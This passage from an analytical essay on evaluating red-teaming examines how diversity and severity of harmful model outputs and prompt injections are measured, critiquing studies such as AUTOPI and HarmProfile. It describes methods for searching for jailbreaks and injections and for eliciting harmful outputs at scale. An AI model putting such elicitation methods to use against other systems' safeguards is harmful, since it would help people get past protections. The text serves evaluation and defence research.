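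This comparison favours the method that trained on the grid. As a partial check, the researchers relabelled the attack styles with a language model that wasn't used in training, and their method's QD-score was still 25% to 34% higher than GFlowNet's. The lead therefore doesn't depend on one set of style labels. It could still depend on the taxonomy, which stayed the same, and on the risk labels, which came from the classifier that guided the training. The researchers left tests with other taxonomies to future work. They also compared cells rather than embedding distances, so their result shows that pursuing embedding diversity left gaps in this grid. It doesn't show that a high embedding score is usually misleading.

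### Many techniques in similar texts

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, found disagreement in the other direction. They compared systems that search for prompt injections, drawing samples of 98 successful injections from each. For each sample, they counted how many of the 34 techniques in a taxonomy appeared and computed the Vendi score. One system averaged more techniques than another (18.9 versus 14.9) but had less than half its Vendi score (3.4 versus 8.0). Across all six systems and variants, the rank correlation between the two measures was only about 0.4.

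Both results can be correct because a single text can contain several techniques. In the system with the Vendi score of 3.4, five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of the successes. Variations on one text that combines many techniques will have a high technique count and a low Vendi score. Harmful outputs could show the same pattern if each were a long answer that touched on several categories.

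Success rates can also disagree with coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from He and colleagues in which a search that only refined what already worked succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

The disagreement can also develop over time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, alternately trained an attacking model and a defending model, rewarding the attacker only for success. In three runs, the average cosine distance between attacks on the same goal fell by 37% to 39% after 12 rounds, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Some of the fall in distance occurred because the attacks grew to as much as twice their original length. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to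 32%.

The three runs lost nearly the same amount of embedding diversity but ended with different mixes of strategies. In one run, a single family of strategies made up 79% of the final successes. In another, the largest family made up 32%, and three others made up between 17% and 30% each. The embedding scores alone would not have shown this difference. However, the family labels are weak evidence, because Tava gave each attack the label of the closest of seven short descriptions, measured with the same encoder as the diversity score, and no person checked the labels.

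The timing of the measurement also mattered, because in two runs diversity rose, with peak increases of 41% and 66%, before it fell. Someone who measured it only once, early on, would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

### Which measure to believe

Embeddings are sensitive to wording, and category counts depend on a taxonomy's category boundaries. Either wording or boundaries can make the two measures disagree, so the evaluator has to find out which one did.

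| Pattern | Possible explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High embedding diversity, few categories | Different wording or details; several kinds of harm in one broad category | Mask details, then read the texts that remain far apart |
| Low embedding diversity, many categories | A shared template; labelling errors; several labels per text; differences that the encoder misses | Remove shared passages and relabel a sample |

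If a claim is about coverage of a named taxonomy, the category count is the right measure, provided the labels are sound. For example, a low Vendi score doesn't refute an evaluator's claim that her outputs reach five of six fraud categories. If all the outputs are phishing, they cover only one category, however high the Vendi score is. The embedding score is still useful for detecting near-copies in different categories.

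If the claim is about kinds of harm that the taxonomy doesn't separate, neither embedding diversity nor category coverage is enough to support it. Suppose all 100 of a model's texts are phishing messages, but their embeddings are far apart. The evaluator should read some of the most distant pairs. If the messages rely on different deceptions, the category is too broad for her purpose and she should divide it. If they differ only in tone or setting, the embedding score is mostly measuring style, much as it did with the paraphrased mathematical solutions.

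### Masking, labelling and sample size

Several precautions make the two measures easier to compare. Damianakis and Psounis used most of them, so their study is a good test of how much these precautions help.

Before computing embeddings, they masked the goal of each injection, along with names, addresses and account numbers, to compare how the texts were constructed regardless of what the attacker was asking for. An evaluator comparing kinds of harm should leave the goal unmasked.

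Labellers should be blind to which system wrote a text and which category it was supposed to fit. In this study, a language model labelled each text in three separate calls, and a label counted if it appeared in at least two. Of 132 injections that the study's system wrote to order, only 78% contained the requested technique.

Blind labels also contain errors, and three calls to one model can make the same mistake. Damianakis and Psounis checked a sample by having one author settle the labels on which trial calls disagreed, but this doesn't correct mistakes that the calls share. The model provider's safety filter also blocked 5.2% of the calls, so about 10% of one system's successes were left out of the count, while most other systems lost few or none. The problem could be worse with harmful outputs, since a filter may block the most serious texts. The number of unlabelled texts should therefore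 appear next to each model's coverage.

Even at equal sample sizes, which system shows more techniques can depend on the size the evaluator picks. With eight successes each, a rival system showed 14.3 techniques and the broadest version of the authors' system showed 10.1. With 98 each, the rival showed 20.4 and the authors' system showed 22.9. The rival's texts combined more techniques, so its count started higher but then grew more slowly, and the authors' system took the lead at about 60 successes. Evaluators would need to compare the systems at several sizes to see this crossover.

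The system with the highest embedding diversity depended on the encoder. With the main encoder, the authors' broadest version was narrowly ahead of the rival on mean distance, 0.47 to 0.45, and the two tied on the Vendi score at 9.7. With the other encoder, the rival led clearly, with a Vendi score of 13.9 against at most 11.8 for the others. These results don't show which of the two systems is more diverse by embeddings. But the system with 18.9 techniques ranked last with both encoders among those that adapt to their target, so its low embedding diversity was probably real.

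### Cross-testing

The most informative check in these studies uses neither distances nor categories to decide the result. Yun and colleagues tested whether training a model to resist one set of prompts would also protect it from another set. They compared GFlowNet with their own method, Active Attacks, in three steps:

1. They collected 1,024 prompts from each method.
2. They trained one copy of the target model to refuse GFlowNet's prompts and another copy to refuse those from Active Attacks.
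3. They tested each copy on prompts from the other method.

Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a copy of a small Qwen model hardened on GFlowNet's prompts. GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy hardened on Active Attacks' prompts. Active Attacks had the higher success rate for all four target models, averaging about 28.1%, compared with about 0.24% for GFlowNet.

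The size of the gap is uncertain. For the small Qwen model, the 31.28% figure had a standard deviation of about 25.5 percentage points over three repetitions. The paper's headline claim of a more than 400-fold gain is also sensitive to small changes in the lower figure, because that figure is close to zero. For one of the other targets, the lower figure was exactly zero, so the ratio would be infinite.

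Another way to test coverage is to harden a model on one set of prompts and attack it with the other. If the first set contains every important kind of failure in the second, the model should resist most of the second set. If many prompts still succeed, the first set has a gap that matters for defence, whether or not an encoder or a taxonomy detects it. The test also shows which set has the gap, which diversity scores can't do because two sets can have identical Vendi scores and contain entirely different failures.

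Cross-testing measures coverage only relative to another set. The prompts from Active Attacks reached 6 of Llama Guard's 11 categories, so near-perfect protection against GFlowNet's prompts is no evidence of protection in the remaining five. If two sets share a gap, cross-testing won't reveal it. The result also depends on how the hardened model generalises and on how strong the attacks are. A more persuasive prompt of a familiar kind could succeed where a weaker one failed, and so look like a new kind of failure.

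The design of Active Attacks also makes some asymmetry likely. The method starts with an ordinary GFlowNet search, hardens the target model against the prompts it finds, and searches again, keeping prompts from every round. Its collection therefore includes prompts much like GFlowNet's, plus others that worked against a partly hardened model. This is a legitimate way to widen coverage, but a cross-test against an independent search method would be a harder test.

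A model that refused every request would pass any cross-test. Yun and colleagues found that hardening barely changed their model's results on six tests of general ability. This is reassuring, but those tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. Tava measured refusals of harmless prompts and found that the refusal rate rose by at most 3.6 percentage points in the defending models.

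The evaluator with two sets of fraud texts could run a similar test without retraining either model. She could train a filter to tell model A's texts from harmless business messages, count how many of model B's texts it misses, and then repeat the test with A and B swapped. If the filter trained on B's texts catches nearly all of A's, but the one trained on A's misses many of B's, B's set probably contains most of what is in A's and something more. She should train both filters on the same number of texts and set them to the same false-alarm rate on harmless messages, because a filter that flags almost everything will seem to have been trained on a broad set.

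## A profile of harmful outputs from 23 models

*HarmProfile* scored harmful outputs, whereas most of the red-teaming studies scored attack prompts. Ma and colleagues elicited more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 language models in 13 families, then rated each model on how harmful and how varied its outputs were. They conclude that both harmfulness and diversity increase with a model's general capability. Their evidence is stronger for diversity than for harmfulness, and one of their experiments shows that a model can produce far more kinds of output than its diversity score suggests.

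### What the dataset contains

The researchers ran nine models on all 57 subcategories of their taxonomy and the other 14 on only 15 subcategories, one from each broad category. This covers 723 of the 1,311 possible pairs of model and subcategory, or 55%. The main comparison of all 23 models uses only those 15 subcategories. According to the dataset card from Ma and colleagues, financial scams represent fraud in this smaller set and malware represents cyber offence. A model's fraud score in the main comparison therefore does not measure how it handles phishing, document forgery or spam.

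The number of outputs in a category mostly reflects how many the researchers collected. Hate and discrimination has the most, 9,767, but more than 5,000 of them came from a single follow-up experiment in that category.

Ma and colleagues call an output "validated" if it passed automatic checks on its format, label and length (at least 50 words) and did not exactly repeat an earlier topic label. No expert checked whether the content was accurate or usable.

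The models date from July 2025 to May 2026. Eight of the 23 are versions of Qwen, none is from Anthropic, and the only ones from OpenAI and Google are small or open-weight. The paper's findings may not extend to the strongest models of the time, although it calls all 23 frontier models.

### How the diversity score works

Ma and colleagues took the idea of scoring diversity at three levels from Ding and colleagues. For each pair of model and category, they calculated the score in five steps:

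1. Compute 1 − Self-BLEU, averaged over runs of three, four and five words.
2. Compute the average cosine distance from each output to its 16 nearest neighbours.
3. Sort the outputs into topic clusters and compute the share of all clusters that contain at least one of the model's outputs.
4. Rescale each of the three results so that the lowest value among all pairs of model and category becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
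5. Average the three rescaled results.

The rescaling in step 4 is:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

This makes the final score relative to the other models in the study. Suppose the word-level results range from 0.40 to 0.80 and one model's result is 0.70, which rescales to 0.75. If its other two rescaled values are both 0.50, its diversity score is 0.58. If the researchers then add a highly repetitive model with a word-level result of 0.20, the first model's rescaled word-level value rises to 0.83 and its diversity score to 0.61, although its outputs have not changed.

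Most models scored between 0.50 and 0.72, and Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on a broad range of harmful scenarios instead of a few templates. The scores alone can't support that, because rescaling always stretches the results from 0 to 1, so a group of uniformly repetitive models could get the same scores. The unscaled results would be better evidence.

The three parts correlate with one another at 0.47 to 0.51. The researchers say this confirms that the parts capture complementary aspects of diversity. Correlations of this size are compatible with that, but would also appear if the three parts measured the same thing with a lot of noise.

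### Topic clusters that come from the outputs

In step 3, Ma and colleagues measured coverage of topics found in the harmful outputs themselves, rather than topics listed in advance in a taxonomy. They found these topics with BERTopic, a program that turns each text into an embedding, clusters the embeddings, and picks out words that characterise each cluster (Grootendorst, 2022). A model that reached 100% of the clusters would have covered all the topics found in the tested models' outputs. If none of those models wrote about a particular kind of fraud, its absence would not lower the score.

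Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide outputs into topics. For financial scams, BERTopic found 87 topics, which the researchers had GPT-5.5 merge into eight themes, such as investment fraud, recruitment fraud and romance scams. A model's outputs could easily cover all eight themes but miss many of the 87 topics.

BERTopic may also produce different clusters when it is run again on the same texts. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard implementations often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index measures agreement between two groupings of the same texts, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. The paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason to stress the problem, but independent results also suggest that the clusters are unstable. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, examined 1,140 BERTopic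 runs on two collections of text. In one series of runs on the larger collection, the number of sentences left without a topic ranged from 41,846 to 62,180. Part of that range comes from Compton's deliberate changes to the settings and part from chance.

BERTopic leaves out texts that don't resemble enough others. This matters particularly for harmful outputs, because an unusual output may not count towards any topic, even though it is perhaps the one an evaluator would most want to read.

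Clustering also replaces the safety classifier that Ding and colleagues used to measure topic diversity. BERTopic usually clusters general-purpose embeddings, so differences in wording or format may affect the topics it finds.

### The harmfulness score

The harmfulness score averages two ratings. The first comes from StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that grades each output from 0 to 1. The second is a win rate, for which GPT-4o-mini compared ten of each model's outputs in each category with those of three other models and picked the more harmful one each time.

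The two ratings correlate at only 0.41. Averaging them lets a high rating make up for a low one, so a model with ratings of 0.90 and 0.40 gets the same 0.65 as a model with 0.65 on both. The average therefore doesn't ensure, as Ma and colleagues argue it does, that a model must rank highly on both to count as robustly harmful. Taking the lower of the two ratings would enforce that requirement.

A win rate is also relative to the other models, so the average would stay the same even if every model's outputs became half as dangerous. The harmfulness score can help rank these models, but it is a poor way to track whether models in general are getting safer.

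### What the heatmaps show

Two heatmaps show the results, one for harmfulness and one for diversity, with a row for each model and a column for each category. Every model produced some harmful content in all 15 categories. Overall harmfulness ranges from about 0.40 to 0.70.

A model's scores can vary widely within its row. GLM-5.1 scores 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanisation, while Grok-4.1-Fast scores 0.87 on helping to attack other models' safeguards and 0.35 on reproducing copyrighted material. Ma and colleagues argue from such contrasts that a single safety score hides where a model's risks lie, which is a good reason to report categories separately. But the contrasts may come partly from the categories, because StrongREJECT could grade some kinds of content higher whichever model wrote them. Finding out what is unusual about GLM-5.1 would require comparing it with other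 models in the same column.

Small differences between cells may be due to chance. If the win rate for each cell comes from 30 comparisons, its 95% margin of error is about 0.18 near the middle of the scale, which adds a margin of about 0.09 to the harmfulness score. The contrasts above are much larger, but a gap of 0.05 between two models in one column would be weak evidence of a real difference.

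In a separate plot of the embeddings, the texts on hate and privacy form tight groups, while those on fraud and illicit activity are more spread out. The researchers suggest that fraud and illicit activity allow more varied outputs. A simpler explanation is that the taxonomy has six subcategories each for fraud and illicit activity, but three each for hate and privacy.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much the models' outputs overlap, which diversity scores alone would not show. They used MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6, which come from different companies, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 with one another. Models from the same family tended to overlap more than models from different families.

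### Nine models in detail

The paper's appendix gives the separate parts of the diversity score for the nine models the researchers ran on all 57 subcategories. The harmfulness column here is the average StrongREJECT grade alone.

| Model | Outputs | Word level | Sentence level | Topics reached | Average | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5,700 | 0.804 | 0.490 | 72.9% | 0.674 | 0.712 |
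| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5,514 | 0.764 | 0.504 | 68.2% | 0.650 | 0.773 |
| Gemma4-31B | 5,500 | 0.747 | 0.539 | 64.5% | 0.644 | 0.665 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5,560 | 0.744 | 0.490 | 69.1% | 0.642 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,340 | 0.734 | 0.479 | 66.0% | 0.624 | 0.772 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 5,196 | 0.629 | 0.476 | 55.9% | 0.555 | 0.743 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 4,373 | 0.617 | 0.497 | 48.3% | 0.532 | 0.654 |
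| GPT-5.4-Nano | 4,848 | 0.797 | 0.390 | 39.8% | 0.529 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 5,469 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 34.8% | 0.371 | 0.610 |

GPT-5.4-Nano ranks second at the word level but eighth on the other two measures. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that its outputs vary more in wording than in topic. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite repeats more words but includes more topics, yet the two models have nearly the same average, so they would look alike to a reader who saw only the averages.

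The averages in this table match the plain mean of the three parts, without the rescaling in step 4. The sentence-level results cover a much narrower range than the other two parts, so they have less influence on a plain mean. Rescaling each part over these nine models moves Gemma4-31B from third place to second and widens the gap between Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Nano from 0.003 to about 0.15.

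The number of outputs may also affect how many topics a model reaches. Across the nine models, those with more outputs tend to reach more topics, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Some of this is probably mechanical, since an additional output can add a topic but can't remove one. But the number of outputs can't explain all of the difference, because Qwen3-Coder-30B reached the fewest topics with a fairly large number of outputs. Drawing the same number of outputs from every model would show how much of the difference remains.

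Ma and colleagues also say that models with more harmful outputs tend to have more diverse ones. In this table, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.68, but it drops to 0.33 without Qwen3-Coder-30B, which ranks last on both. So among the other eight models, the harmfulness of a model's outputs only weakly predicts their diversity.

### Model size in the Qwen 3.5 family

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers compared five Qwen 3.5 models to isolate the effect of size. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word they process. The other three use all their parameters for every word.

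| Total parameters | Active parameters | Harmfulness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The three largest models score higher than the two smallest on both harmfulness and diversity, but the order differs between the two measures. The 27-billion model is the most harmful, and the 122-billion model is the most diverse. The 4-billion model is less diverse than the 9-billion model but slightly more harmful.

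Ma and colleagues suggest that harmfulness depends more on active parameters and diversity more on total parameters. In the table, diversity does correlate more strongly with total parameters (a rank correlation of 0.9) than with active ones (0.6). But harmfulness correlates equally with both (0.6), and the model with the fewest active parameters, 3 billion, is far more harmful than the models with 4 billion and 9 billion. With only five models, even the correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence.

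### Diversity and general capability

For a broader test, the researchers compared both scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Diversity correlated with these ratings at 0.55 (p = 0.018) and harmfulness at 0.35 (p = 0.149). A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so only the correlation with diversity is significant.

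The p-values show that the correlations don't include all 23 models. With 23, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of about 0.007, and one of 0.35 would have a p-value of about 0.10. The published values fit 18 models, perhaps because the other five had no LMArena rating. With 18 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.81 for diversity and from −0.14 to 0.70 for harmfulness. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the models are independent and several belong to the same family.

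Ma and colleagues read the gap between 0.55 and 0.35 as a sign that safety training partly suppresses how harmful outputs are but is less effective at narrowing their range. This would matter a great deal to developers if it were true. But the argument compares a significant correlation with a non-significant one, which is not the same as showing that the two correlations differ. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this type of inference very common but incorrect. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, recommends testing the difference directly and compares ten ways of doing so. One of them, the Williams test, uses this formula:

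t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) ÷ (2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) ]

R = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two correlations with capability, r̄ is their average, n is the number of models, and r₁₂ is the correlation between harmfulness and diversity. Ma and colleagues describe r₁₂ as positive without giving a figure, but one can calculate the result for a range of values.

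| Correlation between harmfulness and diversity | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 0.04 |

The difference is significant only if harmfulness and diversity correlate at about 0.9. Data from the nine models in the appendix suggest a lower correlation, so the difference is most likely within the range of chance. Even a significant difference would not show that safety training caused it. Showing that would require comparing the same models with and without the training.

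Because of the correlation of 0.55, a developer could get a better diversity score in *HarmProfile* by releasing a weaker model. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns of the opposite problem, where developers improve a safety score that tracks general capability without making models any safer. It argues for measures that control for capability. To judge whether one company's safety training is better than another's, an evaluator should compare models of similar capability.

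### How the collection procedure affected diversity

Ma and colleagues used a procedure to discourage each model from repeating itself. It measured how similar each new output was to earlier ones, combining embedding similarity with word overlap, and steered the model towards different material when the similarity was too high. It also barred a model from using the same topic label twice.

This is a sensible way to collect a varied dataset, but it makes the diversity score harder to interpret. The first two parts of the score measure word overlap and embedding distance, the same kinds of similarity that the procedure was reducing. A high score depends partly on how varied a model's harmful outputs are and partly on how well the model responded to the steering. Comparing the 23 models with each other is still fair because they all went through the same procedure, but comparing their scores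 with those of a model sampled without steering would be misleading.

Steering may also explain why diversity rose with capability. Other researchers have found the opposite for ordinary writing. *NoveltyBench* (2025) gave models the same prompt ten times and counted the distinct answers. Models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o gave fewer than three on average, while small models such as Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.2-1B gave the most. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that the better a model's command of a language, the less diverse its writing in that language, though the data can't show that one causes the other.

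These results don't necessarily conflict with *HarmProfile*. A capable model may tend to repeat the same answer when asked the same thing repeatedly, yet be better than a weak model at producing new answers when steered to. If so, the 0.55 correlation reflects an ability to vary on request. Ma and colleagues could test this by repeating the collection without steering. If the correlation disappeared or reversed, their conclusion that capable models cover a broader range of harm would hold only for people who deliberately seek variety.

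### The saturation experiment

Ma and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps producing new topics as more outputs are collected. They collected more than 5,000 outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one subcategory, hate speech about protected attributes such as religion or disability. New topics appeared quickly at first, but few appeared after around 3,000 outputs, and the model then mostly recombined earlier themes. They saw the same pattern with Grok-4.1-Fast and GLM-5.1.

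None of the 23 models reached more than half of the topic clusters, and the models levelled off on overlapping but different sets of clusters.

The levelling off may mean either that the model had run out of harmful topics it could write about, or that the procedure had stopped eliciting new ones. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 propose 100 topics missing from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's outputs, then gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash one at a time. It produced a valid output for all 100. If the model had reached the limit of what it could write, it should have failed on many of them. Ma and colleagues therefore attribute the plateau to a limit of elicitation, not of the model's capacity.

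The conclusion is convincing for this subcategory. The plateau came after thousands of outputs and despite steering, but naming the topic was enough to get past it. An evaluator who stopped at the plateau and concluded that the risk space had been explored would have missed at least 100 topics.

It is less clear how much further the model's capacity extends. "Valid" again means passing the automatic checks, which don't test whether an output is as harmful as the earlier ones or differs from them in anything but its target. Each of the 100 topics names a different group of people, and writing hateful text about a new group may require little more than changing the name. A new topic in malware or biological weapons could require technical knowledge that the model lacks. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in those domains before assuming that a plateau there also comes from elicitation.

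The plateau may be partly a product of the clustering, because BERTopic forms a topic only when enough texts resemble one another. If 5% of the 5,000 outputs were about subjects that came up only once, those 250 subjects would never have become topics, and the curve of new topics would still have flattened.

The finding that no model reached more than half of the clusters probably depends on which outputs were pooled. In the appendix, where the pool was different, six of the nine models reached more than half, and MiniMax-M2.7 reached 72.9%. Each model's share of the topics tends to be larger when fewer models contribute to the pool. Adding a 24th model with unusual outputs would lower every other model's coverage, even if those models stayed the same.

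Small sample sizes are another problem. The nine models in the appendix averaged between 77 and 100 outputs per subcategory, whereas new topics in the saturation experiment kept appearing until about 3,000 outputs. Every model therefore probably still had many topics left to produce when its coverage was measured. The coverage figures are closer to a measure of how quickly a model moves from topic to topic than of how many topics it would eventually reach.

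The diversity score therefore can't be read as a model's total capacity for harmful output. Qwen3-Coder-30B reached about half as many topics as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it might have written about the rest if someone had named them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe only what the models produced under one elicitation method, and that a different method, encoder or clustering program could change the rankings. They are less careful in their abstract, where they suggest that frontier models harbour "increasingly dangerous knowledge", because the score that rose significantly with capability measures the variety of what the models produced.

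The evaluator with two fraud models could adapt the second half of the experiment by pooling the topics from both models' outputs, adding others from fraud investigators, and prompting each model with every topic. If model A's outputs were more diverse but both models could write about every topic, their scores would differ because of what they produce when they aren't given a topic.

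## Why varied outputs need not be severe ones

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same ten fraud topics and rates the severity of each output from 0 to 1. Model X produces one text on every topic, each with a severity of 0.2. Model Y produces one text on each of two topics, both with a severity of 0.9.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 10 | 2 |
| Highest severity | 0.2 | 0.9 |
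| Topics with severity above 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal-weight average of topic coverage and severity | 0.60 | 0.55 |

X ranks first on diversity, but Y ranks first on worst-case severity. If texts with severity below 0.5 are too mild to matter, X has no topics of concern and Y has two. Averaging diversity and severity hides this difference. X gets (1.0 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.60 and Y gets (0.2 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.55, so X looks slightly worse. A third model that covered six topics at severity 0.6 would also get 0.60, the same as X, although all six of its topics are above 0.5.

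### How evaluators score severity

Red teamers have often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that this greatly exaggerates harm. They proposed a graded score, StrongREJECT, which Ma and colleagues later used in *HarmProfile*. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and grades how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. With both grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

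score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal has a "refused" value of 1 and a score of 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.875.

A full score means that an answer is detailed and convincing, not that it is true or could do much damage. A polished spam message and a polished plan to manipulate a market could both score 1. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that people could check the answers, so a high score on those requests does not indicate rare knowledge.

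The win rates in *HarmProfile* come from pairwise judging, in which a judge picks the more harmful of two texts. This method needs no rating scale, but it doesn't show how much more harmful one text is than the other. *RankJudge* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between telling two items apart and rating them accurately on an absolute scale. Ties are also a problem, and they are likely when most outputs are mild. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that a standard method of ranking from pairwise results did poorly when many comparisons were ties.

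Judges may also prefer a text for reasons unrelated to harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that clinicians' choices between two medical answers are a poor guide to safety. It recomputes the ranking after reversing every choice in which a clinician preferred the answer they had rated less accurate or more harmful.

Experts can judge whether an answer would work, but they are expensive and they disagree. For example, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, two technical and two operational experts rated each plan. Another expert stepped in if scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale.

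Risk assessors often rate likelihood and impact separately and multiply them:

risk = likelihood × impact

Multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood accounts for the chance that someone would use a text successfully, which a rubric for the text alone leaves out. But the product is $1,000 for both a 50% chance of losing $2,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million, and a developer may care much more about one than the other. Likelihood is also hard to judge from a text, because it depends on who has the text and what they could already do without it.

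### How accurate the scores are

To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and treated the median rating as correct. The automated score was off by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for a program that only looks for refusal phrases. Much of this accuracy comes from recognising harmless answers. Among answers that people rated above 0, the average error was 0.196, only slightly better than an older GPT-4 judge's 0.212. An evaluator who has already discarded the refusals should therefore expect errors closer to 0.2, which is as large as model X's severity.

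*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nearly 20 scorers could rank harmful answers above refusals, off-topic answers and empty ones. The best prompted language-model judge, StrongREJECT, scored 0.750 out of 1. The judges' most persistent error was giving high harm scores to answers that agreed to help and then stopped. One judge gave such answers an average of 0.961 out of 1, although it was instructed to treat them as harmless.

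The top result, 0.823, came from counting how many words from a reference harmful answer reappear in the new one. The test suited this method because the harmless answers were refusals, off-topic or very short, and none was long and fluent but factually wrong. Word matching would also be a poor choice for a study of diversity, since it tends to score harmful answers low when they differ from the reference.

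Offensive language is also a poor indicator of harmfulness. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of only −0.1 between a score for hateful, abusive or profane language and its harmfulness score.

People and language models can agree closely on yes-or-no questions about harm. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person and a language-model judge decided whether answers gave usable harmful help, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety classifiers agreed less well, with pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. Each classifier was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others, so switching classifiers could change a heatmap of severity.

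Agreement on degrees of severity is harder to establish. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that people and language-model judges gave the same grade from 1 to 5 about 85% of the time. However, each sample was graded on 20 safety principles, most of which probably don't apply to it, and that would make many of the matches easy. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model graded the severity of mental health conversations from 1 to 5, while experts said only whether each conversation was harmful. The model's verdicts on harmfulness matched the experts' 78% to 87% of the time, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39, probably because most of the conversations were harmful and two raters would often agree by chance. Because the experts didn't grade severity, the study can't show that a grade of 4 is worse than a 3.

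Expert agreement varies greatly between fields. Researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety reached 0.853 when rating 50 harmful responses for *FUSE* (2026). Three mental health experts reached only 0.186 when rating the severity of potential harm in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), and they disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. Their disagreement was systematic and reflected different clinical approaches, so averaging such ratings may produce a score that matches no expert's view.

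The language-model judge in *FUSE* ranked the harmful responses much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.63, but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap was smallest for the most harmful responses. A judge like this would overrate the severity of mild texts, which would favour a model like X in any measure that combines diversity and severity.

An evaluator can't necessarily fix these problems with a more elaborate grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on four sets of expert-graded texts. Putting the whole rubric in a single prompt gave the largest and most consistent improvement, reducing error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders. One set contained harmful answers, and the correct grade for each was the number of raters, out of three, who had called it harmful. A middle grade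 could therefore reflect disagreement among the raters rather than moderate harm.

### Ways to combine diversity and severity

Four methods keep more of the difference between X and Y than a plain average does, or at least serve a clearer purpose.

| Method | Model X | Model Y | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count topics above a severity threshold | 0 | 2 | How many separate serious problems to fix |
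| Report the highest severity in each cell | 0.2 in ten cells | 0.9 in two cells | Whether the model is safe enough to release |
| Show the severity distribution for each category | All texts at 0.2 | All texts at 0.9 | Where to direct safety training |
| Quality-weighted Vendi score | 2.0 | 1.8 | Which outputs to send to expert reviewers |

The evaluator discards outputs below a severity threshold and counts the topics that remain. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, set X, whose texts cover 10 topics, would have a count of 0 if every text had a severity of 0.49 and a count of 10 if every text had a severity of 0.51. Reporting the count at several thresholds would show how much the choice matters.

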